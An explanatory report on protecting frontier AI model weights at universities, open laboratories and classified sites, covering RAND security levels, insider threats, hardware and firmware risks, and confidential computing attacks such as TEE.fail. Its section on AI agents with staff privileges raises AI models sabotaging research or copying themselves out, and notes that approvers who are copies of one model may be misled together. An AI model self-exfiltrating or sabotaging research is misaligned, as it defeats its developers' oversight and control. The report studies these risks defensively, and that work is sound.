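The chat interface is an advantage over the shared file systems at universities and open laboratories. If researchers can reach the model only through chat, neither they nor malicious code on their desktops can open or copy the weight file. The protection depends on whether those researchers can also run their own programs on the nodes or storage that hold the weights. This matters for Venado because it also runs simulations, which normally involve custom code.

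It is also hard to limit output from the machine as a whole because simulations can produce very large files that researchers need to move. *Security Architecture Overview* avoids this conflict with "weight enclaves", separate areas inside an already isolated network. An enclave contains only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training, fine-tuning or running the model. All code must pass testing and be digitally signed before it can run there.

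Each enclave stays in one building, and a physical limit on its outgoing bandwidth is intended to stop the weights leaving even if every other measure fails. Chat answers are small enough to get through despite the limit. A laboratory could adopt part of this design by putting the model on dedicated nodes and storage with a slow connection to users. Simulations elsewhere in the machine could keep their fast connections. No public information indicates whether Los Alamos has done this.

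Confidential computing would protect the weights from the people who run the servers. In the SL5 outline, the weights arrive encrypted, only the AI chip can decrypt them, and the chip re-encrypts any data before the host computer can read it. An administrator with full control of the host would still have only an encrypted file. Commercial products do not yet offer this much protection. According to *Security Architecture Overview*, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, a later generation than Venado's, still rely on the host's processor for part of their isolation, and commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks.

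According to the outline, even a chip that runs only approved code could leak a model's weights, because an attacker might combine several permitted operations to send them out. Nobody sells such a chip, so accreditation cannot supply one, and formally verified chips present a similar problem. The lack of these chips is therefore weaker evidence of poor security at a classified site than a missing output limit would be, because the site could install a limit now.

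A classified site also protects only its own copy of a model's weights. OpenAI had to keep o3 on its own systems to serve other customers, and the 2026 security reviews placed the company at or just below SL3. The standard model would therefore have been easier to steal from OpenAI than from Los Alamos. A classified site's protection matters most for a model that exists nowhere else, such as a version further trained on classified data.

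### Why the SL5 catalogue starts from IL6

The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished draft, starts from Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Defense Department's standard for Secret cloud data, then changes the selection of controls and adds new ones.

IL6 combines four sets of requirements in a fixed order: FedRAMP High, CNSSI 1253, an overlay for classified information, and the Defense Department's own additions, known as FedRAMP+. Where two sets conflict, the later one applies. For example, if FedRAMP High allowed 30 days for a task and CNSSI 1253 allowed 14, the limit would be 14 days unless the overlay or FedRAMP+ changed it.

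IL6 is a convenient base because it uses the SP 800-53 catalogue, so each control can be marked as kept, changed or new. It also includes FedRAMP High, whose controls RAND already requires at SL4. Finally, it applies rules for classified information to modern cloud data centres, which are more like an AI company's systems than older government computer rooms are.

However, IL6 would need changes to serve as SL5. It covers information only up to Secret, while RAND asks for protection equivalent to TS/SCI. It is also meant for providers serving government customers, so some of its controls may be unnecessary for a company guarding its own research network. There is also no reason for a standard for classified documents to require weight enclaves or copy-resistant interfaces.

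The draft catalogue also includes optional overlays for organisations that make more pessimistic assumptions. One is for those that treat AI systems as possible insider threats, and another is for those that assume the firms constructing the building cannot be trusted.

Some frontier models already run in IL6 environments. In November 2024, Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude in a Palantir environment accredited to that level. Such an environment has the controls that the SL5 catalogue starts from, but would still need the catalogue's changes and additions.

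### Outside attackers have crossed isolated networks

According to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, classified nuclear weapons systems are on isolated networks but "are not immune to cyberattacks". A 2008 breach of the American military shows that an outsider can get in.

William Lynn, then the deputy defence secretary, disclosed the breach in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive, and someone plugged the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. From there the code reached a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. *The Washington Post* later reported that the code had infected the Defense Department's Secret network and JWICS, the network for Top Secret intelligence.

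The code, known as agent.btz, could copy itself to any drive connected to an infected computer, so staff spread it when they moved files between networks. It could also write information to the drive, which could then be sent out when someone used the drive on a computer with internet access. According to the *Post*, analysts at the National Security Agency discovered the code when they noticed a program inside a classified network trying to contact its creators. The military banned flash drives for more than a year, and the clean-up took about 14 months.

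Neither account establishes that the attackers obtained classified files. Isolation may have helped, because the code could not send data over the internet. Weights would be harder to steal this way than documents, because the file is much larger and someone would have to carry out a drive big enough to hold it. But large portable drives are now common, and code that remains inside a network for months could move a model out in pieces. Sabotage is easier than theft because the attacker does not have to get data out. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection.

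The breach dates from 2008, and the military has since tightened its rules on removable media. It still counts against treating TS/SCI accreditation as proof of SL5, because the attackers reached a TS/SCI network. It also shows why RAND wants a limit on outgoing data in addition to isolation, since the military's own transfers carried the malicious code across the air gap.

CSIS is more concerned about the systems around an isolated network. AI projects also use unclassified computing clusters, areas for preparing data, and cloud tools shared with companies, and an attacker may prefer to target these instead of the classified machine. CSIS also points out that if commercial models are kept in nuclear weapons laboratories, the United States might interpret an attempt to steal one as spying on its nuclear arsenal and retaliate far more strongly. This could deter some thieves, but it could also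 turn commercial espionage into an international crisis.

### The price of isolation

Moving Venado to the classified network cut off several research projects that were using it. Vox reports that this was a major reason for planning two new machines. A laboratory that wants both secure weights and open science may need to buy separate hardware for each, and Vox says one supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

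Outside researchers can use a model in a classified facility only if they have a clearance, a reason connected with the laboratory's work and access to a terminal on the network. This excludes most university scientists, foreign collaborators and independent groups that test models for dangerous behaviour. The restriction mattered little for o3, because anyone could use the same model through OpenAI's public service. But if a developer kept its most capable model only on an isolated network, almost nobody outside could check the developer's safety claims.

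A classified facility also limits what people inside it can access. Los Alamos National Laboratory built another AI tool, Terrier, to search more than two million classified documents. Its developers told the laboratory's magazine that working on the classified network had been difficult, partly because they had to make sure each user had the clearance and need to know for each file. A model trained on all those documents would raise a harder problem, because it might reveal material to users who lacked permission to see it.

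Isolation also slows updates. By December 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and each new model would have needed another transfer to reach Venado's users. Security updates need transfers too, which makes it harder to meet RAND's SL3 deadlines of two and seven days. A delay gives more time to an attacker who is already inside, although an operator could argue that an isolated machine can safely wait longer.

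To reduce these burdens, the SL5 outline would let most research staff work outside the weight enclaves, including from remote offices on the same isolated network. Training across several sites would still be difficult because large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on physical media. *Security Architecture Overview* suggests that sites might exchange encrypted drives once a day, but calls the idea speculative. Today's distributed training methods exchange updates far more often.

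## Could an insider copy the weights?

Isolating a network does little to stop the people who run it from copying a model's weights. Someone with the right account can do so with a single command, and every kind of facility has several groups of staff with such accounts.

### Who can reach the file

System administrators have the widest access. On most clusters they can use the root account, which can read, change or delete any file on a machine regardless of its permissions. They can also act as another user, so if they copy the weights, the logs may show it under someone else's name. Encryption stops administrators from reading the weights only if they cannot get the keys.

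Storage and backup staff can copy an old checkpoint without accessing the machine that trained the model, and the research team would see no change in its own files. Vendor engineers repair equipment on site or remotely. When they replace a failed disk, they may take the old one away with data still on it.

Researchers can usually open their own project's files. An outsider who takes over a researcher's account gains the same access, so RAND expects measures against insiders to limit the damage from stolen accounts too.

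### The odds of recruiting an insider

Recruiting an employee is easier than most people assume, according to RAND, because the recruiter can lie. A foreign agent can pose as anyone and choose a story that suits the target. For example, the agent might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that copying a file will help slow it down. Extortion can begin with a small favour, after which the recruiter threatens to expose the employee.

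The table gives RAND's estimates of the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company. For amateurs and opportunistic criminals (OC1 and OC2), every figure is 20% or less.

| Approach | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery or persuasion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Extortion | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
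| Pressure through investment or legal ties | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Access agreed with the organisation's leaders | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These figures are rough, but the jump between OC2 and OC3 helps explain why the threat model first includes insiders at SL3. The last two rows show why screening only junior staff is not enough, since an investor or executive could arrange access that looks legitimate.

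### RAND's measures at each level

The lower levels set only general limits on access. At SL1, users have only the privileges their role requires. At SL2, the security team frequently removes permissions that people no longer need, but a whole development team may still have access to sensitive assets.

At SL3, RAND allows no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an output-limited system, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and no outside service has access to the weights. Security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect.

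SL3 also requires an insider threat programme. The organisation runs background checks on all employees and repeats extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a Defense Department study of cases from 1985 to 2017, which found that other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest of almost 40% of employees convicted of taking data.

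SL3 requires multiparty authorisation for full copies of the weights and changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours, between proposing and approving a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

The insider programme RAND recommends at SL4 has two tiers. Everyone with access to the internal network is subject to rules equivalent to the National Insider Threat Policy, which the US government applies to organisations that handle classified information. People with direct access to the weights undergo checks like those in the Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also recommends occasional integrity testing. It is unclear how well such tests predict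 who will steal, but some have deterred misconduct.

At SL5, even authorised staff may not interact with the system alone. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material receive physical protection, which makes extortion harder. Nobody can recover a lost encryption key, so an attacker cannot bribe a help-desk employee to issue a new one.

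### How a two-person rule can fail

Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing a two-person rule through approval software or through split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a cryptographic key. An administrator with root access may be able to switch off the approval software. Under split knowledge, a single administrator could copy the encrypted weights but not read them. The weights still have to be readable while the model runs, so an administrator of the machine running it might copy them from memory unless that machine uses confidential computing.

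The two-person rule also fails if both people are dishonest, or if one approves whatever the other asks. Two-person rules also protect the key that secures the internet's domain name system, and IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* warns that poor personnel security would jeopardise this shared control.

### How the three kinds of facility compare

The table compares what the rules require. An individual site may do more.

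| | University centre | FISMA-moderate system | Classified facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | No general rule for open clusters; enclaves screen people before access | Before access, to a depth the agency chooses | Background investigation and clearance |
| Number of people with access | No cap | No cap | No cap, but each person needs a work reason |
| Two-person rules | No general rule | Not in the baseline | For some keys and nuclear weapons work; no general rule for copying files |
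| Monitoring of administrators | Varies on open clusters; enclaves log administrators' actions | Logs administrators' actions | Also monitors individual users on classified computers |
| Removal of access | Often depends on a professor on open clusters; enclaves remove it when someone leaves | By a deadline the agency sets | Also when someone loses their clearance |

Few universities could screen every student and visiting researcher twice a year, as SL3 would require for anyone with access to weights. A controlled enclave has fewer users and stricter account rules, but SP 800-171 does not specify how thorough the screening must be. Either a criminal records search or a full investigation could satisfy the requirement.

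Control PS-3 in the moderate baseline also requires organisations to screen people before granting access, and lets each organisation decide when to rescreen them. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains that agencies match the depth of vetting to the damage someone in the post could do. An administrator might undergo a more thorough check than an ordinary user. But the agency may not have considered the value of a frontier model when it judged how much damage the administrator could do.

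The moderate controls that Guo and colleagues list for supercomputers include several that would make theft harder. The operator must record administrators' use of special privileges and let only some administrators manage the logs. It must also divide sensitive duties among people, supervise maintenance workers who lack their own authorisation, and disable the accounts of people it considers high-risk.

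The baseline does not include dual authorisation. Dividing duties is weaker protection, because even if one person manages accounts and another manages the logs, a third can still copy the weights alone.

### Clearances and insider threat programmes

A clearance is an official decision that someone is trustworthy enough to see classified information up to a certain level. The applicant fills out a long form, the SF-86, on matters such as past jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, also interview the applicant and people who know them. An official then weighs the risks. The government has largely replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated checks flag events such as an arrest.

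A person with the clearance also needs a work-related reason to open a particular file, a rule known as need to know. The rule is harder to apply to administrators, because their work requires access to systems holding files they have no reason to read.

Organisations that handle classified information must also run an insider threat programme. NIST's description of the programme, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, includes a senior official in charge, staff training, monitoring of individual users on classified computers, and a central team that combines technical evidence with other information. Personnel records are particularly useful because disputes with colleagues and lasting resentment precede some insider crimes. Using these records raises privacy concerns, so NIST wants lawyers involved.

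### The Energy Department's programme

The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories that run Venado and other classified supercomputers, set up its insider threat programme in 2014. *Nuclear Security*, a May 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department still had not put all the required measures in place. According to the report, the department did not ensure that employees learned to identify and report possible threats, and it had not clearly defined the responsibilities of contractors, who run most of the laboratories.

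The department had not met seven of 26 minimum requirements, according to The Hill's *Watchdog*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had pointed out four of the seven in a March 2022 memo, Defense One (2023) reports. Independent reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations over the years, but the department did not formally track its responses, HSToday notes.

Part of the problem was how the Department of Energy organised its insider threat programme. Exchange Monitor's *Energy Department efforts to root out insider threats still piecemeal* reports that the department split the work between its internal security office, which included the senior official for insider threats, and its counterintelligence office, which analysed and responded to incidents. The counterintelligence office reported separately to the energy secretary. The department had also not worked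 out how much money or how many staff the programme needed. *The Department of Energy’s Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center*, published by the DOE Office of Inspector General in March 2023, examined whether the department had a single centre for assessing insider threats and made six further recommendations.

According to Fox News, GAO's review also mentions about 250 insider incidents in 2017, the latest year with data, most of them unintentional. Clearances and other protections still applied, and an unmet requirement does not mean that anyone stole secrets. The department changed the programme's leadership in February 2023 and may have fixed some of the problems since. Even so, a classified site that falls short of the National Insider Threat Policy lacks one of the measures RAND requires at SL4.

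### Three thefts by people with clearances

Edward Snowden began copying National Security Agency files in 2012 while working as a contract systems administrator in Hawaii. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he had removed more than 1.5 million documents, some of which he gave to journalists in 2013. The main failure was that he could copy large amounts of data to removable storage without anyone else's approval. The NSA then introduced a two-person rule for administrators, and its director said the agency would cut their number by about 90%. Both changes resemble measures RAND requires at SL3.

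Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the CIA, stole the agency's hacking tools in 2016. After a dispute at work, managers had withdrawn some of his administrator rights, but he still had another way into the server and used it to copy backups. The CIA did not discover the loss until the following year, when WikiLeaks published material from the theft under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force found that users shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable media.

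The Vault 7 case most closely resembles a theft of weights. The task force estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure would hold several copies of a one-terabyte model, so the size of a weights file offers little protection against someone with administrator access. He took the data from backups, which resemble the old checkpoints that an AI developer might leave on less secure storage.

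Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts and had a Top Secret clearance with SCI access. From 2022 he shared secret intelligence with an online chat group. Supervisors had seen him taking notes on classified material and had told him to stop looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, but he kept his access. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of his unit had deliberately withheld some of what they knew. As a result, the Air Force missed the chance to remove his access. He copied out text and photographed documents. Those methods would not work for the billions of numbers in a model's weights, but a computer technician with similar access might be able to copy the file.

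Millions of Americans hold clearances, so these cases do not show how often vetting fails. But all three men had passed vetting, and the most useful remaining safeguards were limits on what one person could do and a quick response to warning signs. RAND's examples include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade.

### Staff tiers in the SL5 Standard

A private company cannot grant its staff government clearances. The SL5 Standard instead assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical systems. A separate document defines the levels in full. All staff complete a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, but the company can check their answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use.

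| Tier | Checks and monitoring | What staff must accept |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access, and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring than for SenL-2 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also dual authorisation and giving notice of travel |
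| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Also intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

SenL-5 staff must escort anyone else who enters the most protected areas, including SenL-4 staff and vendor engineers, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. At least one SenL-5 custodian must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. These rules would have prevented Snowden and Schulte from working alone, provided that they also had no remote access to the system.

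The standard requires repeat screening less often than RAND does. Its interval is 18 months for SenL-1, falling to 13 months for SenL-5, whereas RAND calls for screening every six months at SL3. Warning signs can trigger an earlier check, and continuous monitoring may make the interval less important. But even at SenL-5, a company that followed only the standard's timetable would not meet RAND's screening requirement for SL3.

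Private vetting may still fall short, because a company cannot search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant has worked for a foreign intelligence service. *Personnel Screening*, the SL5 Task Force's draft of the screening control, lets a company either use the sensitivity tiers on its own or enter a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to trust. The partnership would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law.

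### Should only a few dozen people have access?

RAND's experts were split over whether a company must cut access to the weights to the low tens of people. A simple calculation supports a cut. If each person with access independently had a 1% chance per year of stealing the weights or helping someone else steal them, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 18% with 20 people and about 63% with 100. The 1% is illustrative, but the risk rises with the number of people with access, whatever the true figure is. A company can also vet and protect 20 people more thoroughly than 500.

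But researchers need to work with a model to improve it and test its safety, and the machines need staff at all hours. If only a few people have access, their absence or departure can stop the work. A small group may also be easier for a foreign intelligence service to identify and target. And the calculation overstates the benefit of reducing the number of people with access if no single person can copy the weights.

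Sudden restrictions on access can be disruptive, as a US export order showed in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department required a licence to give any foreign person access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from the models, according to Just Security. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The order covered use of the models rather than their weights, but restricting the weights to people eligible for US clearances would exclude many of the same employees.

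RAND proposes letting many people use the weights while very few can copy them. Members of the public already use weights this way when they send text to a chatbot and receive text back. Researchers who want to adjust a model need more, so RAND proposes two functions for them that do not return the weights themselves. One takes an input as a list of numbers and returns the results of the model's final layer. The other takes information about the errors in those results and works backwards to calculate how the input affected them.

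Security staff would have to check such functions carefully, because even one that returned a single weight per call could let a researcher reconstruct the whole model by calling it billions of times. A function that let researchers choose their own measure of error could also leak the weights, though less obviously. Research that needs direct access would still require an output limit or an isolated network.

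Interfaces resolve much of the dispute over researchers but less of the dispute over administrators, who maintain the servers and could bypass the interface unless encryption or a two-person rule stops them. A university or laboratory could therefore keep hundreds of users and apply its strictest screening and supervision to the few people who run the storage and the interface.

### AI agents with staff privileges

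Some of those administrators may soon be AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson also count as insiders. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that AI systems, like people, vary in how trustworthy they are, and that outside attackers can turn them against their organisation.

The SL5 Standard's threat model also includes AI models that try, without an outside attacker, to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of this risk, but version 0.1 of the standard contains no measures specifically for it.

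Some controls on human insiders are easy to apply to AI agents. An operator can give each agent its own account, restrict its permissions and revoke them immediately. But a cap of 20 people able to copy the weights would have to count agents too, because it would achieve little if hundreds of agents could also copy them. A two-person rule would also be weak if both approvers were copies of the same model, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the other.

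## Can the operator trust the hardware?

Software enforces most limits on staff and AI agents, and it depends on chips and firmware (the built-in programs that operate devices) made by other companies. A server contains several small processors besides the main one, each with its own firmware. An attacker who controls one of these small processors may be able to copy the weights without the operating system detecting it.

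### Below the operating system

| Component | Normal job | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator, such as a GPU | Runs the model | Read the weights, which have to be unencrypted during computation |
| Network card | Moves data between machines | Copy unencrypted weights as they pass |
| Storage controller | Reads and writes disks | Copy files that the server has not already encrypted |
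| Boot firmware (UEFI) | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system | Load an altered operating system |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators manage the server remotely | Restart the server, change how it boots, replace other firmware |

Guo and Tomlinson describe the baseboard management controller (BMC) as a separate processor on the motherboard that works independently of the operating system. Administrators use it to restart a crashed server, read its temperature or install firmware without walking to the machine. An attacker who takes it over gets the same powers. Known BMC flaws can leak login details, allow full remote control or open a way into the main system. RAND cites one set of firmware flaws that became public in July 2023 and affected millions of computers.

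In a large cluster, a management network connects the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) of all the servers. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise there can spread across the cluster. It recommends isolating this network, treating it as one of the operator's most sensitive systems and vetting the companies that supply the firmware.

Attackers can use software to exploit weaknesses in an accelerator's hardware without opening the machine. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers altered values in a GPU's memory and made a model much less accurate. This is sabotage, which RAND's levels do not cover.

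### Why firmware survives a reinstallation

After a break-in, administrators often erase a server's disk and reinstall the operating system. This leaves the boot firmware unchanged because it is stored on a separate flash chip on the motherboard. The firmware runs before the operating system and with higher privileges, so malicious code in it can alter the new system as it loads. Guo and Tomlinson note that such code can survive even if the hard drive is replaced.

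An attacker first needs full control of a server to install it. Guo and Tomlinson say an attacker could get this by renting an entire physical machine from a provider or by compromising the BMC. Typical university clusters are less exposed to the first method because their users submit jobs without administrator rights. A cloud company that rents out whole machines has to make sure one customer leaves nothing behind for the next.

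The main defence is a hardware root of trust, a component that an attacker cannot alter. It checks the firmware before the firmware runs, the firmware checks the next program, and so on until the operating system has loaded. Even SL1 calls for modern devices with a root of trust. The checks stop firmware that lacks the maker's digital signature, but not a flaw or backdoor in firmware the maker has signed.

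Firmware also affects how many independent security layers a facility has. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an accelerator's firmware implements its other protections, so anyone who can change it can disable memory isolation, attestation and encryption together. Two protections that rely on the same firmware therefore count as only one of RAND's independent layers.

### What each level demands

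At SL3, RAND wants the organisation to buy all work devices, including servers and peripherals, from suppliers it has reviewed and found relatively secure. These suppliers should be reputable and independent, with no allegations of espionage or of undermining security. The SL3 deadlines for critical updates also apply to firmware.

A review of this kind depends on what is publicly known about the supplier. RAND's examples of supply-chain attacks include Crypto AG, a respected Swiss maker of encryption machines. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and sold foreign governments machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. For decades, a buyer who checked the company's reputation would probably have approved it.

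Besides vetting the seller, an organisation at SL4 must audit the source code of all hardware used on its devices and validate the hardware as secure. RAND calls network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap". Manufacturers rarely publish the full source code of their firmware or the designs of their chips, so a buyer cannot complete this audit without the manufacturer's help.

At SL5, the organisation must either develop its own hardware or buy only hardware that extremely reliable sources continuously vet and recommend. RAND's example is a short list of suppliers drawn up by the national security community. The organisation must also formally verify the components most important to protecting the weights. This verification covers only the design, and the factory could still produce a chip that differs from it, so the buyer has to trust the manufacturer or find a way to inspect the chip.

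Thiergart and colleagues suggest examining critical components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. These methods are good at finding an added or substituted part, but a small change inside a chip with billions of transistors would be much harder to detect.

### How universities buy hardware

There seems to be no published account of the security terms that universities set when they buy supercomputers. Many universities send vendors a standard questionnaire, HECVAT, which higher-education groups developed mainly for cloud services. Its questions are more about how a vendor protects university data than how it makes chips or firmware.

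Federal law bars universities from spending federal grant money on certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. The ban resembles RAND's advice to avoid suppliers accused of espionage, but it covers only a few named companies and does not require a review of other suppliers.

A controlled enclave does not have to do much more. Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which the Defense Department enforces, has no section on supply chains; NIST added one in Revision 3 in 2024. CMMC Level 3 requires a plan for supply-chain risks, but the universities known to be certified hold Level 2. An enclave can therefore meet all 110 requirements of Revision 2 without taking the SL3 measure of reviewing the company that made its servers.

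A university could add such a review fairly easily. Getting an audit of a GPU's firmware would be much harder. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that there are few important makers of AI hardware, so buyers have little leverage. A university that buys a few hundred GPUs has even less leverage than a company that buys a hundred thousand.

### What the moderate baseline covers

Federal systems have clearer rules. The moderate baseline requires a supply-chain risk plan (SR-2), supplier reviews (SR-6), inspection for tampering (SR-10) and measures against counterfeit components (SR-11). As written, these requirements come close to RAND's SL3 rule on sourcing.

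The baseline leaves out SR-9, which requires a programme to protect equipment against tampering throughout its use. NIST adds that control only in the high baseline. SR-10 lets the organisation choose which components to inspect and when, so one laboratory might visually check a few randomly chosen servers while another X-rays every GPU.

Facilities may also fall short of these rules in practice. KPMG graded six Energy Department sites and found none effective at keeping out counterfeit components, which is a reason to ask a laboratory for its inspection records.

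### Classified sites use commercial chips

Owners of classified systems can vet suppliers more thoroughly than a private buyer can, partly because they can draw on intelligence about a company's owners and foreign ties. They can also control delivery. NIST's catalogue suggests hiding the buyer's identity from the seller and using tamper-evident packaging and trusted shippers. These steps make it harder for a foreign agency to intercept a particular shipment.

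According to Thiergart and colleagues, CNSSI 1253, the instruction for classified systems, also requires boot integrity checks on every component that supports them.

None of this gives a classified site its own source of accelerators. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that Venado uses Nvidia's GH200 superchips, which Nvidia also sells commercially. The laboratory does not appear to have published how it vetted the suppliers or controlled the delivery. Because Venado was first used for open research, staff would also have needed to check or rewrite its firmware before moving it to the classified network.

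A flaw in a widely used Nvidia chip could affect a university, an open laboratory and a classified site at once. The classified site would still be better protected, because malicious code on an isolated network has fewer ways to send the weights out. But a backdoor could remain in the machine for years, and accrediting the building and network would not remove it.

### Trusted-supplier programmes

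The US government has tried to secure the manufacture of some chips through its Trusted Foundry programme. Under it, the Defense Department accredits companies that design, manufacture, package or test chips for sensitive systems. Thiergart and colleagues think the programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors.

The programme also does not cover the most advanced accelerators. GlobalFoundries, long one of its main manufacturers, stopped developing its most advanced generation of chips in 2018. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper chips, including those in Venado. In 2024, the US government awarded Intel up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for defence. That could narrow the gap, but only if accelerator designers use the protected production lines.

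Accredited factories may be more useful for simpler parts. At SL4, RAND recommends that every connection between the weights and the outside world pass through specialised hardware that has few features and cannot run arbitrary code. A chip that only forwards requests and answers does not need the latest manufacturing process. An operator could have an accredited factory make that chip and still buy its GPUs from Nvidia.

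### How a model owner can check a remote machine

Suppose an AI company wants to run its model on a university's machines without letting the university's administrators copy the weights. Confidential computing is meant to make this possible. It runs software inside a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the main processor and the GPU work together to create one. In outline, the company would proceed as follows:

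1. The company encrypts the weights and sends them to the university but keeps the decryption key.
2. The university starts a confidential virtual machine. This is a computer simulated in software, and the processor encrypts its memory with keys that the university's own operating system never holds.
3. The processor measures the software loaded at launch, producing a kind of digital fingerprint, and signs the result. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and signs a report on its own state.
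4. The company checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers and that the measurements match the software and settings it approved. This check is called remote attestation.
5. If everything matches, the company sends the decryption key to the virtual machine through an encrypted channel.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. Connections between GPUs are encrypted too.

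Root access would no longer be enough to copy the weights. If an administrator changes the approved software before launch, the fingerprint changes and the company withholds the key. Once the model is running, an administrator can read only encrypted memory.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that confidential computing slows a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. These figures are for running a model, not training one. University clusters typically run jobs directly on the hardware, so a centre would have to introduce confidential virtual machines and change how its scheduler assigns work.

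### What the owner still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the university with trust in the chip makers. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes one system that relies on it. Users do not have to trust the infrastructure provider, the host's operating system or the network, but they do have to trust Intel and Nvidia to isolate memory correctly and report the true state of their devices. A chip with a backdoor added at the factory could still produce a valid report.

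The owner must also trust the software inside the virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's technology, reports that the virtual machine handles all sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full control over the GPU's configuration. Attestation confirms which program is running but not whether it is safe, so approved software with a flaw that leaks weights will still pass every check.

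*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation reports also do not say where the hardware is, so an owner cannot use them to tell a guarded data centre from a rented garage. The paper proposes identifying individual GPUs by small differences in their timing and linking them to a place on the network.

RAND sets stricter conditions than ordinary confidential computing does. At SL4, the protected area must generate and keep the key that encrypts the weights, run only audited and signed code, and output only the model's responses. It must also resist physical attacks.

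### Attacks with physical access

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix presented *TEE.fail*, an attack on the trusted execution environments of recent servers. As SecurityWeek explains, the attacker places a device between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. The processor encrypts that data, but in a way that produces recognisable patterns, which the researchers used to recover secret keys.

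Some of the recovered keys were those that processors use to sign attestation reports. A dishonest host with such a key can obtain a valid report for an unprotected machine. The researchers also used this to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing, although they had attacked the main processor, not the GPU. In the university example, the AI company would complete every check correctly and then send its decryption key to a machine whose operator could copy the weights.

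The attack worked on fully updated machines and used equipment that cost under $1,000, The Hacker News (2025) reports. Even a small criminal group could therefore afford it, although someone would have to open a server and fit the device. Intel and AMD do not plan to issue fixes, according to SC Media.

This is consistent with how the products are designed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that trusted execution environments defend against software attacks, and that manufacturers have traded resistance to physical attacks for speed. It concludes that an owner has to assess a machine's surroundings separately from its attestation report.

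The GPU itself is harder to reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* notes that encryption has made it more difficult to reconstruct a model by listening to the connection between processor and GPU. It does not cover more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside. Common AI software keeps the weights in that memory in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes scattering and reordering the weights so that a raw copy of the memory would be harder to turn back into a model.

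Confidential computing is still useful at all three kinds of facility, because most attackers and many administrators work remotely. It is most useful where guards and locks already keep people away from the servers, as at a classified site. At a university, a technician who can open a server unsupervised could defeat it. RAND asks for the technology only "when available", so a facility without it does not clearly fail SL4. But a facility that uses today's products has not met RAND's conditions.

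### Will suitable accelerators exist in time?

The SL5 Standard calls for an accelerator that protects the weights even if an attacker controls the server around it. The chip itself must control which parts of its memory the server can read, encrypt the data it exchanges with other chips, run only signed code and prove its identity with a key built in at the factory. It must also detect tampering wherever data is unencrypted, and it might respond by erasing that data.

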